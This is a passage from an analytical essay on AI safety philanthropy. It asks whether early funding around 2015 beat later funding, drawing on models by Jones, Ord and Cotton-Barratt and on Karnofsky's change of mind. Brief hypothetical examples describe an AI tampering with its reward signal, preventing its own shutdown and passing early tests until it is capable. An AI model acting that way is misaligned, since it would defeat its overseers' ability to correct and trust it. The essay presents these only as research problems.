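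A field with a few ideas vastly better than the rest belongs near the top of the table, and its first dollars are worth even more than the logarithmic rule suggests. A field with an almost unlimited supply of mediocre but useful projects belongs near the bottom. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round is only weak evidence of where AI safety belongs. Applicants asked for nearly $100 million, which suggests a donor willing to lower the standard could have spent much more. But nobody measured how much worse the rejected proposals were, and a steep drop in quality would point to a high exponent.

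The calculation also requires donors to recognise the best opportunities. In a field experiment described in *Below the Surface*, grant evaluators systematically gave lower ratings to the most novel proposals. If the best early work on AI safety looked strange to reviewers, some of it may have gone unfunded until later, and the value of new grants would have fallen more slowly than the table implies.

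### Jones's curve for spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones used a very different curve. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of national income people should give up to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, even if they care only about their own lives. He assumed that the risk depends on spending according to

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *φδ*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*αNx*</sup>

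Here *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, *α* measures how effective the spending is, and *Nx* is the total spent by *N* people who each pay *x*. Risk falls quickly at first and then levels off at (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub>. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which Jones described in slides from August 2025 as a reduction from 1% to 0.75%.

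Returns diminish from the first dollar on this curve, but too slowly for a philanthropist to notice. Marginal value halves only after society has spent a year's GDP, about $30 trillion for the United States. Increasing total spending from $1 million to $100 million would reduce marginal value by about 0.0002%. Over that range the curve is practically a straight line, so neglectedness gives no advantage.

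The value of the first dollars is also finite, and on Jones's figures the first $1 million lowers the risk by only about 0.00000001 percentage points. Wiblin's estimates for a $10 million field implied about 0.007 points for the same sum, roughly 600,000 times as much. A factor of five comes from assuming a 5% risk instead of 1%, and nearly all the rest comes from the shape and calibration of the curves. Jones chose his curve to study spending on the scale of whole percentage points of GDP, not to describe a field with two organisations. He had no data on the curve's shape, so it doesn't refute the idea that the first dollars were unusually valuable, though it does show that a serious model of AI risk can leave that idea out.

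Because the first dollar has a finite value, the best amount to spend can be zero. In Jones's approximation this happens when

*ξ* × *T* × willingness to pay < 1

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives. Willingness to pay is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk would cost, measured in years of GDP per person. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If only 10% of the risk were removable instead of 50%, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. With logarithmic returns all the way down to zero, it would always be worth spending something, however hopeless the problem looked.

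Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best choice was to spend nothing in 33.1% of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. A strong case for spending on AI risk can therefore rest on the size of the danger and a reasonable chance that money would reduce it, without any special advantage for early donors. But that case is not a reason for a donor in 2014 to have given then rather than after the field had grown.

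### Which results need a logarithm

A donor needs to assume only diminishing returns, not the logarithmic rule, to judge whether an earlier dollar does more good than a later one, all else equal. Based on annual spending, a 2014 dollar was worth 3.75 times as much as a 2016 dollar under the logarithmic rule, 1.9 times as much under square-root returns and 1.6 times as much with an exponent of 0.375.

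Soares's preference for $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years is also fairly robust to how quickly returns diminish. Ignoring investment returns, it makes sense under the logarithmic rule if the field at least doubles in that time. Square-root returns would require fourfold growth, and an exponent of 0.375 would require about sixfold growth. Someone who expected AI safety to attract large funders could easily have predicted any of these growth rates.

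The hundredfold gap between a $1 million field and a $100 million one is much more fragile, because it depends on the logarithmic rule holding across the whole range. If returns grew with the square root of funding until the field reached $10 million, and with the logarithm after that, the gap would be about 32-fold. With square-root returns throughout, it would be tenfold, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the other inputs in the estimates of 2015 to 2017.

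Comparisons between causes have the same weakness when people score tractability separately from neglectedness. Under square-root returns, doubling a $100 million field solves ten times as much of the problem as doubling an otherwise identical $1 million field. The larger field should score two points higher for solvability on 80,000 Hours' scale. Someone who gives both fields the same score by judgement has assumed logarithmic returns, perhaps without meaning to.

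A threshold can make early dollars worth less than later ones. If a field needs about 15 collaborators before it makes much progress, the third group of five people is worth more than the first. Whoever funds the first five is then betting that someone else will fund the other ten.

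## Did neglect signal an opportunity, or a problem nobody could yet work on?

A field can also be small because the people best able to work on it doubt that they would make progress. In that case, the shortage of researchers is a reason for donors to hesitate as well as a reason to give. There was reason to suspect this of AI safety in 2014, since most mainstream AI researchers had not worked on it.

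### Neglect as a warning

If researchers avoid hopeless problems, neglected problems will on average be less tractable than others. Suppose that half of all important problems are workable, and that researchers neglect 10% of the workable ones and 90% of the rest. Then only one in ten neglected problems is workable. A donor who assumes that half of them are will overestimate the workable share by a factor of five.

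That is a large correction, but much smaller than the hundredfold advantage that the logarithmic rule gives a field with a hundredth of the spending. To cancel that advantage, neglect would have to lower the chance that a problem is workable from 50% to 0.5%. That would require researchers to overlook only about one workable problem in 200, which seems too much to expect.

Scale and tractability can also depend on each other. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) gives an example in which someone flips a coin to choose between two puzzles and hides the chosen one in a box. One pays $1,000 but has only about a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so multiplying them suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. (The post's figures are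 ten times too high.) The true value is just under $1, because the $1,000 prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle.

AI risk could have the same structure. Suppose it is equally likely that making AI safe is easy or hard. If it is easy, the remaining risk is 1% and doubling the field would avert a tenth of it. If it is hard, the risk is 20% and doubling the field would avert a thousandth of it. The expected reduction in risk from doubling the field is 0.06 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk by the average share averted would instead give 0.53 points, about nine times too much.

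Many people in 2015 accepted the danger but thought it was too early to do anything about it. When the blogger Scott Alexander set out a five-step case for AI safety research that year, his readers mostly accepted that people would eventually build human-level AI, that progress would continue far beyond that level, and that human survival would then depend on the AI's goals. They doubted that useful research could start already. Part of the discussion was about what Alan Turing could have done about computer hacking in 1945, when his best idea might have been to keep the punch cards in a locked box, away from German spies.

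Karnofsky had given significant weight to a similar worry, that "the important approaches to AI will be so different from today's" that early technical work would probably be irrelevant.

It is harder to show that experts had examined the danger and dismissed it. GiveWell looked for people with sophisticated arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for. It considered an Edge.org discussion of Bostrom's book representative of the arguments against worrying, and found those arguments largely unconvincing. Many addressed weaker claims, such as the idea that conscious machines would act out of negative emotions. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) describes the AI community as concerned about the potential risks to society, but that doesn't show that researchers knew how to reduce them.

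### Other reasons for the neglect

Researchers may ignore a workable problem because they have little to gain from it. No company could sell protection against systems that did not exist, and many of the people who would benefit had not yet been born. Karnofsky saw weak incentives in AI research, and he had also heard that some researchers avoided the subject for fear of appearing unserious.

These explanations make neglect less informative. If poor incentives lead researchers to neglect 60% of workable problems instead of 10%, about four in ten neglected problems are workable, and a donor who gives a neglected problem a 50% chance of being workable is nearly right. But poor incentives cannot raise that chance above 50%. To justify a higher estimate, a donor needs evidence that people can make progress on this particular problem.

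Alexander listed problems that people had already identified. A system that learns from rewards may discover that it can tamper with the reward itself. People who can press a button to stimulate certain parts of their brain through electrodes do something similar, pressing it thousands of times an hour and losing interest in everything else. A system that decides by formal calculation may obey anyone who threatens a large enough punishment, however unlikely that punishment is. The same difficulty arises in Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. A system that takes its orders literally may kill everyone if told to bring about world peace.

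Alexander would have been very surprised if future AI used neither reward learning nor formal decision-making, so he expected some of these problems to arise whatever the details of its design. Since people had already done some early research, he concluded that such research was possible.

Alexander's examples show that people could find problems early, which is easier than solving them. He pointed out that people had thought about Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a fully general answer, and that a survey of AI researchers suggested only 25 years remained. He meant this as a reason to start, but a donor could equally take it as a sign that a few more philosophers would make no difference. Alexander was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible, but more than 95% confident in each of the claims about the danger.

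### Karnofsky's change of mind

For years, Karnofsky took the neglect of AI safety as a warning. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) lists the risks of advanced AI first. The full account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, starts in 2007, when he met people who told him about MIRI's ideas. He could follow the basic logic but felt unqualified to judge it. He was most struck that nobody with relevant expertise had endorsed MIRI. He assumed that the experts, whoever they were, had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to engage.

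In 2012 he published his best guess at the missing counterargument. He thought engineers might build advanced AI as a tool rather than as an agent that chooses its own actions, which would make much of MIRI's worry irrelevant.

He began to doubt this explanation after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's topics but had no concrete reasons for dismissing them. In June 2014 he asked whether the inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to do something that might help, and he guessed the latter.

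The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky. He thought its message was much the same as MIRI's and would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem in giving AI the right values. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. By early 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, he had concluded that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks mixed technical and social questions and did not belong to any branch of computer science.

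This is good evidence that experts had not quietly refuted the case for concern. It is much weaker evidence that research would help, because a subject with no experts has nobody to vouch for its research. Karnofsky also worried that the same events had convinced other donors, and that the cause was therefore no longer neglected.

When GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project made AI risk a priority in May 2016, Karnofsky's main doubt was still tractability. He thought that transformative AI might be more than a century away and that early work on its risks "could easily be futile". He had grown more confident partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years, and present methods would be more likely to remain relevant over that period. But if research done in 2016 helps only if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, a 10% chance of that makes the research worth a tenth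 of what it would be if early arrival were certain. Karnofsky accepted a discount of roughly this kind because he thought the stakes more than made up for it.

He had also talked to more people about open technical problems and come to believe that a substantial amount of work was worth doing however long transformative AI took to arrive. His examples included teaching AI systems human values, preventing them from seizing control of their own rewards, getting them to recognise situations unlike those in their training, making their decisions easier to understand, and proving mathematically that they would behave as intended.

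He explained the problem of rewards using DeepMind's Atari player, which learned to choose controller inputs that raised its score in video games. A future system with access to the wider world could get the highest possible reward by altering the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from switching the system off. It might not find this strategy until it was very capable, so it could pass every earlier test. The research problem was to design a system that pursues a goal in the world instead of a signal it can falsify.

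On 24 June Karnofsky added a reference to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper released that month, for readers who wanted more on the technical challenges. The paper came out too late to have prompted his decision in May, but researchers could work on such problems before human-level AI existed.

Karnofsky thought the research could help in several ways. A solution might reduce the risk directly or lead to a better technique later. Even if it did neither, the work could train people who would be useful when the danger was closer, and he thought such a community would be hard to build without concrete problems to work on. The case for funding the research therefore depended less on any particular project succeeding.

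Karnofsky tested his views on AI researchers outside his network and made a special effort to reach sceptics. He requested 35 conversations and had 25, about three-quarters of them with senior researchers. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most people seemed generally supportive. But most had not spent much time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations therefore showed that most of these researchers did not find the plan absurd, but not that it would work. Karnofsky acknowledged "real questions" about whether there was work worth doing, and a danger that he and his advisers were in an echo chamber.

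### Criticisms of the three-factor framework

Wiblin warned in January 2016 that people using the framework could count neglect three times. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, but it may also score well on scale, because it stays serious while nobody works on it, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches. He proposed judging each factor while holding the others fixed, for example by asking how tractable a problem is compared with others that are equally neglected.

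Someone scoring AI safety could easily have counted its neglectedness twice. They might have added two points to its solvability score because all the easy ideas were still available. Under logarithmic returns, the neglectedness score already accounts for those ideas, so on 80,000 Hours' scale the extra points would have overrated the cause tenfold.

Dickens objected in *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016) that the framework assesses problems, whereas donors mostly pay for particular solutions. He recommended using it for a rough overview of a cause, then estimating how much good an extra dollar would do in a specific project and adjusting for the strength of the evidence. His example was Raising for Effective Giving, a charity whose past results he could examine before asking whether new funding would do as well.

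In a reply, 80,000 Hours agreed that Dickens's method suited established projects but recommended judging the cause and the team when funding something new. Organisations change their plans, and a donor who stays within one cause learns things that help with later grants. AI safety was new in 2015 and had hardly any results to extrapolate from, so Dickens's method would have relied on guesses too. His criticism still matters, because a donor could not use a high score for AI safety to choose between funding mathematics at MIRI, machine learning at Berkeley or policy research.

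Kwa's argument about tractability offers some reassurance about neglected problems. His baseline was a problem that a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, and such easy problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thought most solvable problems would be more tractable than that, so the tractability of most should fall within a hundredfold range.

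Wiblin estimated that doubling the effort on AI risk would solve 1% of the problem, which puts AI risk at the bottom of Kwa's range. A problem at the top would be a hundred times more tractable, so even if Kwa was right, a donor still had to ask where in the range AI safety belonged.

Kwa's exceptions are more worrying for AI safety. The range does not apply where returns are known to depart from the logarithmic rule, as with a pile of rubbish where each load costs the same to remove. One reader gave the example of a COVID vaccine. Increasing the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for doses for billions of people. The range also does not apply to problems that are impossible in principle, or to those that nobody has a plan for solving. Kwa thought teleportation might belong to both groups.

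If nobody in 2015 had a plan for tackling AI risk, its tractability could have been far below Kwa's range, and low spending would not have been a reason to fund it. Another of Kwa's readers reported that, according to MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger, MIRI itself saw no promising way to tackle the core of the problem. The problems Karnofsky listed suggest that researchers had plans for parts of it, but it was much less clear whether those parts would ever add up to a solution.

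### Guessing how hard the problem is

People may also treat their best guess about a problem's difficulty as if it were certain. finm was discussing problems where a partial solution has little value, and thought questions in AI alignment could be among them. Suppose the best guess is that a problem will take 10,000 researcher-years, and the rest of the world will supply 9,000. A group that can add 2,000 might think its work will decide whether the problem is solved. But if the difficulty could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, as in the log-uniform example, the group raises the chance of success by only about 2 percentage points.

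Cotton-Barratt replied that relying on a single guess can also make useful work look worthless. If the world will supply only 1,000 researcher-years, another 200 seem useless to someone who is sure the problem needs 10,000. But if the difficulty could fall anywhere in the same wide range as before, those 200 also raise the chance of solving the problem by about 2 percentage points. The reply applies to critics who dismissed early work because future AI would be too different, since they too were relying on one guess about what it would be like.

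He also repeated his point that extra work can produce a solution sooner, which helps less when people need it by a certain time, as they would if someone were about to build a dangerous AI system.

### What Leó Szilárd achieved

Historical cases can also help show whether early work on a distant technology is useful. Some people had cited the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw nuclear weapons years in advance and tried to reduce the danger. MIRI asked Katja Grace to check whether the story was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had separately vetted them. Grace concluded that Szilárd correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that they could matter in the war with Germany, though his actions had less effect.

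| What Szilárd did | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934 | The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military |
| Urged physicists to withhold sensitive results | Many did, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a key result and several powers began weapons programmes |
| Tried to hold back the German project | He probably slowed it somewhat, but it fell far behind for other reasons |
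| Alerted President Roosevelt, with Einstein, in 1939 | Roosevelt set up a committee that does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of US work |

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, why scientists had ignored Szilárd in the 1930s. Wellerstein explained that Szilárd's patent relied on a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody knew existed. Physicists did not discover fission until late 1938. Szilárd planned to bombard one element after another with neutrons, starting with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Some of the reactions he proposed would not have released any energy. Wellerstein thought there was no good reason in 1934 to believe the idea would work. On the evidence they had, scientists were right to neglect the problem, despite its enormous importance.

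Szilárd's years of thought became useful once fission was known. He quickly realised that it might sustain a chain reaction, and he built a small experiment to check that it released extra neutrons. He also persuaded American, British and Danish scientists not to publish their work on fission. This effort ended when Joliot-Curie refused to take part, but it had created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers for security, which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. This supports Karnofsky's view that people who start thinking early can be valuable later, even if their first ideas are wrong. It is much weaker support for funding technical research before anyone knows how the technology will work.

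Historians disagree about how much individuals mattered in the development of the atomic bomb. Ord (2022) devoted a section of a report on the bomb to the "profound impacts" of individual actors. Wellerstein emphasised institutions, though he gave great weight to the science administrator Vannevar Bush. In his account, the decisive event was a 1941 British report which concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. A British emissary convinced Bush of this, and Bush then took control of the research and accelerated it.

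Szilárd's case is also an uncertain guide to reducing risk because some of his efforts were meant to bring the technology closer. He wanted to slow Germany's work while helping the Allies with theirs. He, Bush and Niels Bohr all foresaw a nuclear arms race during the war, but their foresight was not enough to prevent it. Bush lobbied for international control of the bomb before any other country had one, and support for the idea was common until relations with the Soviet Union soured.

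Szilárd is also a single case, remembered because his guess came true. Wellerstein wondered whether a visionary was just "a crank who later turns out to be correct". A fair estimate of how often early action works would have to include the people who prepared for technologies that never arrived, and few historians write about them.

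## Was early work worth more than the same work done later?

The more total effort AI safety receives before anyone needs a solution, the less each unit of work is worth. That total includes later work, because a solution found in 2035 would prevent a catastrophe in 2040 just as well as one found in 2015. In the simple argument for early funding, neglectedness depends only on the work people had already done, which in 2014 was very little. But people could keep working on the problem until someone was about to build a dangerous system, so most of the work might still lie ahead.

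### Current effort and lifetime effort

Suppose researchers have spent 100 researcher-years on a problem and will spend another 9,900 before the deadline. As in the log-uniform example, the difficulty could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. One more researcher-year raises the final total from 10,000 to 10,001, which adds 0.0011 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone who counts only past effort will overestimate the gain at 0.11 points. The gain is the same whenever the extra year comes, as long as it comes before the deadline and nobody else changes their plans.

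Early researchers solve the easiest problems, but others would soon have solved those anyway. If a researcher solves an easy problem in 2015, the person who would have solved it in 2020 moves on to a harder one, and so does everyone after them. By the deadline, the early work has added only one hard problem to those solved.

GiveWell warned in 2015 that early efforts might prove "redundant or comparably inefficient". Early work is redundant if other people would have produced the same results in time, and inefficient if later researchers, with better information and tools, could have produced them with less labour.

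GiveWell supported its reply that AI might arrive sooner than expected with a survey in which many researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs within ten years, though it had not vetted their judgements. It also thought that some of the research would help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if it made no difference to advanced AI. That would give early work some value, but governments and companies were more likely to pay for work on problems they already faced.

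In 2017, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson made a stronger case for waiting. He argued that firms and cities are already more powerful than individuals, yet law, competition and social norms mostly keep them under control. An organisation that lost control of its own AI would lose its investment and face retaliation, so it would have good reason to be careful. Others could mostly wait and deal with problems when they understood the systems better. He added in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019) that resources spent early have an opportunity cost, so people need a compelling reason not to wait.

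Hanson made an exception for "foom", a sudden jump in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. Ordinary institutions might then be unable to control it, and safety would depend more on its initial design. He thought such a jump unlikely. In the example above, it would remove many of the 9,900 researcher-years still to come, including those in which people would have understood the danger best. Early work is therefore less redundant if people will get little warning.

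### Ord's reasons to wait and to start

Ord, who wanted more work on existential risk, had already made Hanson's point about knowing more later in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where he called it nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more serious, that policy mattered more than technical research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Other things being equal, this makes an hour of work more valuable the later it comes.

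But Ord also gave four reasons to start early. The most direct was course setting, which means checking whether a long effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. If effective altruists were training specialists for one risk when they needed people with more general skills, they would waste less effort by changing course in 2015 than in 2025. Another reason was self-improvement, such as gaining education, political influence or better management, because people who do this sooner can benefit from it for longer.

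The largest estimates of the value of early work were based on growth. An early hour of work can produce more hours later, through money that earns a return or new people who recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well lead to a hundred extra hours of later work, which would require growth of about 20% a year for 25 years. He expected this growth to level off once a movement had reached the people most naturally interested in it, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

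Ord's last reason was serial depth: some research has to happen in order, just as builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth. If a solution needs six stages of five years each and AI will arrive in 30 years, researchers have to start at once. Hiring more people at the end will not make up for a delay, so total effort is the wrong quantity to count. Ord was less sure of this reason than of the others. He did not know how far ahead safety research had to start, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

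Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He also thought it plausible that work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value, though he did not say ten times what. If both guesses use an hour of later research as the baseline, an early hour of work on growth was worth more than a hundred times an early hour of research. Neither guess rested on data, but together they suggest funding growth or course setting early, whereas the low spending on research suggests funding research.

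The experts Ord cited thought human-level AI would probably arrive in 25 to 35 years, so he recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more into research on specific risks in the decades after that. He allowed for some early research, which might show whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic respectability or attract donors. In each case he valued the research mainly for its effect on later work.

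One reader of Ord's post thought he had separated research from movement-building too sharply. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract people who like talking about it. Trying to solve a concrete problem can also teach things that planning cannot. This objection fits within Ord's framework but strengthens the case for early research, since a good paper may be one of the more effective ways to recruit researchers.

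### Why uncertain timing favours some early research

The day after the post appeared, another reader made a different argument, based on uncertainty about when AI would arrive. If it might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, the reader suggested, a researcher would do a larger share of all the safety work in the 10-year case. Cotton-Barratt turned this idea into a model in 2015. In a postscript, Ord accepted it as a major additional reason for early research and said the effect could be large.

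The reply combines uncertainty about when AI will arrive, diminishing returns, and the expectation that more people will work on safety in future. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each will have made a relatively large difference compared with arrival in 50 years, when many more will have contributed. People who are not yet in the field can still help if AI arrives late, but only those already able to work on the problem can help much if it arrives soon.

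Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"). He left out arrival after 70 years because work done in 2015 would probably matter less in that case. The value of an extra unit of work is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the unit solves it. Under logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to the work's relevance divided by the total resources the problem receives before people need a solution.

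Writing *S* for soon and *L* for later, the comparison is

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

where *v* is the value of the extra work, *p* is the probability of that arrival time, *n* is the relevance of work done now, and *r* is total lifetime resources. The resource ratio is upside down because more total work makes each unit less valuable.

Using the median estimates he collected gives

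0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

On these figures, AI was four to five times as likely to arrive later as it was to arrive soon. But present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people could see that problem more clearly, and the later problem would receive ten times the resources. An extra unit of direct work aimed at early arrival was therefore about 3.3 times as valuable as one aimed at later arrival.

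The full version also includes how widely each problem's difficulty might range. Cotton-Barratt left this out of the simple formula because it makes little difference. Even if one problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and the other's spanned three, the ratio would change by a factor of two.

Work aimed at the early arrival of advanced AI may differ from AI safety work in general. In the discussion under *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post announcing his paper, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce advanced AI, finding ways to contain it, and assembling good data on human values in case AI systems could learn them easily. He accepted that these projects "could all turn out to be useless". They would be a hedge against early arrival, even though it probably won't happen.

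### When work attracts more work

The direct-work model assumes that extra research today does not change how much research other people do later. Cotton-Barratt did not believe this, so he also built a model at the opposite extreme, in which the work already done drives all of a field's growth. In this model, a 1% increase in the total work done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher until the deadline.

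Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on early arrival and 300 on later arrival. One more researcher-year increases the first total by 1% and the second by a third of 1%. Both totals then grow exponentially, but the percentage increases remain. Under logarithmic returns, a given percentage increase brings the same benefit whether the total is 1,000 or 100,000, so the date of arrival drops out of the calculation. The value of extra work depends only on the probability of each arrival time and on the work already done:

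*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)]

Here *h* is the total work done up to the present. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

The growth model also restores the simple argument for early funding. Past effort is the right measure of neglectedness if each unit of work leads to a proportional amount of later work. If a field grows from 100 researcher-years to 10,000, an extra researcher-year at the start becomes 100 extra by the end, so it is worth 100 times as much as one added just before the deadline. Ord had this multiplication in mind when he wrote of one hour producing a hundred.

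That conclusion needs strong assumptions. Growth has to come from the field's own past work and continue until the deadline. Researchers who join because of a popular book or a striking advance in AI might have come without the early work. If the field reaches a limit on suitable people or money, an early boost gets it there sooner but doesn't make it much larger in the end. Cotton-Barratt thought the assumptions were probably unrealistic and that they favoured work on scenarios in which AI arrives later. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. For example, if each early researcher-year leads to ten researcher-years by the deadline instead of 100, its advantage is tenfold.

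### Who supplied the estimates

Cotton-Barratt got all the figures from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight of them estimated the probability ratio after discussing it, so their answers were not independent. For each of the other ratios he had five estimates, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
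| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total lifetime resources, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The highest probability estimate means that at least one researcher thought AI was more likely to arrive within 20 years than in the 50 years after that. Most of the group disagreed strongly. A small sample from one institute cannot show which view was better, and everyone in it had already chosen to work somewhere that took these risks seriously.

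One person's answer could reverse the result of either model. In the direct-work model, someone who accepted every other median but expected later arrival to attract only 1.4 times the resources would get 0.46 instead of 3.3, making work on later arrival about twice as valuable as work on early arrival. The growth model is even closer to balance. If the probability ratio stayed at 0.22, two of the five estimates of past work, 6.5 and 10, would make early arrival the better target. Using all the lowest or all the highest estimates in the growth model gives a range from 0.17 to 17.

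When future resources are uncertain, the value of extra work depends on the average of one divided by total resources, not on one divided by the average. Suppose later arrival is equally likely to attract five or 50 times the resources of early arrival. The average is 27.5 times, but the formula should use about nine, because extra work is so much more valuable when resources are scarce. Using the average would exaggerate the case for working on early arrival by a factor of three.

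Cotton-Barratt concluded only tentatively in favour of more work on early arrival. He was more confident that neither target was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project aimed at one could easily be worth more than an ordinary project aimed at the other. The medians, 3.3 and 0.66, are close enough to balance to make that a reasonable reading, though the full range of answers is much wider.

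### Research in 2015 or 20 years later?

Both models compare different targets for someone working now. With further assumptions, the same figures can also show whether research was worth more in 2015 than 20 years later. Suppose a researcher-year in 2015 would help whether AI arrived soon or later. A researcher-year 20 years on would be fully relevant if AI had not yet arrived, but would not help otherwise. Neither would change how much work others did.

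The answer depends on how much nearsightedness reduces the relevance of early work. If the early work's relevance to later arrival is *n*, its relevance to early arrival is 1.5*n* by the median estimate. In relative terms, the early researcher-year is worth 0.22 × 1.5*n* for early arrival plus *n*/10 for later arrival, or 0.43*n* in total. The delayed researcher-year is worth 1/10, so the early one is worth 4.3*n* times as much.

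| Relevance of early research to later arrival | Value of early research compared with waiting 20 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 times |
| 23% | Equal |
| 50% | 2.2 times |
| 67%, the highest these estimates allow | 2.9 times |

Early research is worth more than later research if it keeps at least a quarter of its relevance, but even in the best case it is worth only about three times as much. That is far less than the hundredfold advantage the first dollars have under the logarithmic rule when only past spending is counted. At Ord's figure of a tenth, waiting would be better. But a tenth is probably too low for relevance alone, because his figure also covers the chance that others would have done the research anyway, which the model already includes through the total resources.

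The calculation leaves out serial depth, which favours starting early, and investment returns, which favour waiting. It also assumes that a person who waits will still be willing and able to help. One of Ord's early readers pointed out that movements disband and people lose interest.

### Direct work and field-building

Under the direct-work model, donors should have funded research that would help if AI arrived within 20 years, even though later arrival was more likely. Under the growth model, they should have spent more on training, recruitment and making the subject respectable, with later arrival in mind. Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord that work aimed at later arrival was useful mainly because it attracted more attention and work, and that people should design it for that purpose.

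These are different reasons to give early, but people often combined them. Soares did so in MIRI's *Why Now Matters* when he urged donors to give before large funders arrived. If an early donation buys direct research, large funders who arrive later but before the deadline still reduce its value, because their money adds to the lifetime total. But his point about early influence on the field's agenda is a case of course setting, and later funding strengthens it because a larger field then follows the better course.

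Some projects, such as research by a respected academic, might both produce a result that mattered if AI came early and bring students into the field. Field-building alone would have helped little if AI came early because, as Cotton-Barratt noted, encouraging people to consider new careers could take decades to have an effect.

He also suspected that people would avoid work on early arrival for bad reasons. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years. In most of the other 99% of cases, people looking back will think the chance was much lower, perhaps zero, and anyone who spent those 20 years preparing will seem to have wasted their time. People also tend to like close, concrete problems, which might draw them to this work, but he guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger.

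### How quickly to spend

Donors with savings can also invest their money while they wait and have more to give later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a simple model in which earlier spending helps if AI arrives soon, but later spending buys more research. In the model, donors should invest everything and spend nothing on research yet if human-level AI is very unlikely within the decade. Their spending should rise to about 3% of capital a year once the median arrival date is within a few decades. Someone who in 2015 expected AI around 2045 could therefore have justified modest spending or none, depending on how likely they thought early arrival was.

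Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that spending was more urgent. They modelled a single funder who controls all the community's money for AI risk and divides it between research and influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns, research can become outdated, and influence can grow more expensive as competitors arrive. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle and little at either end.

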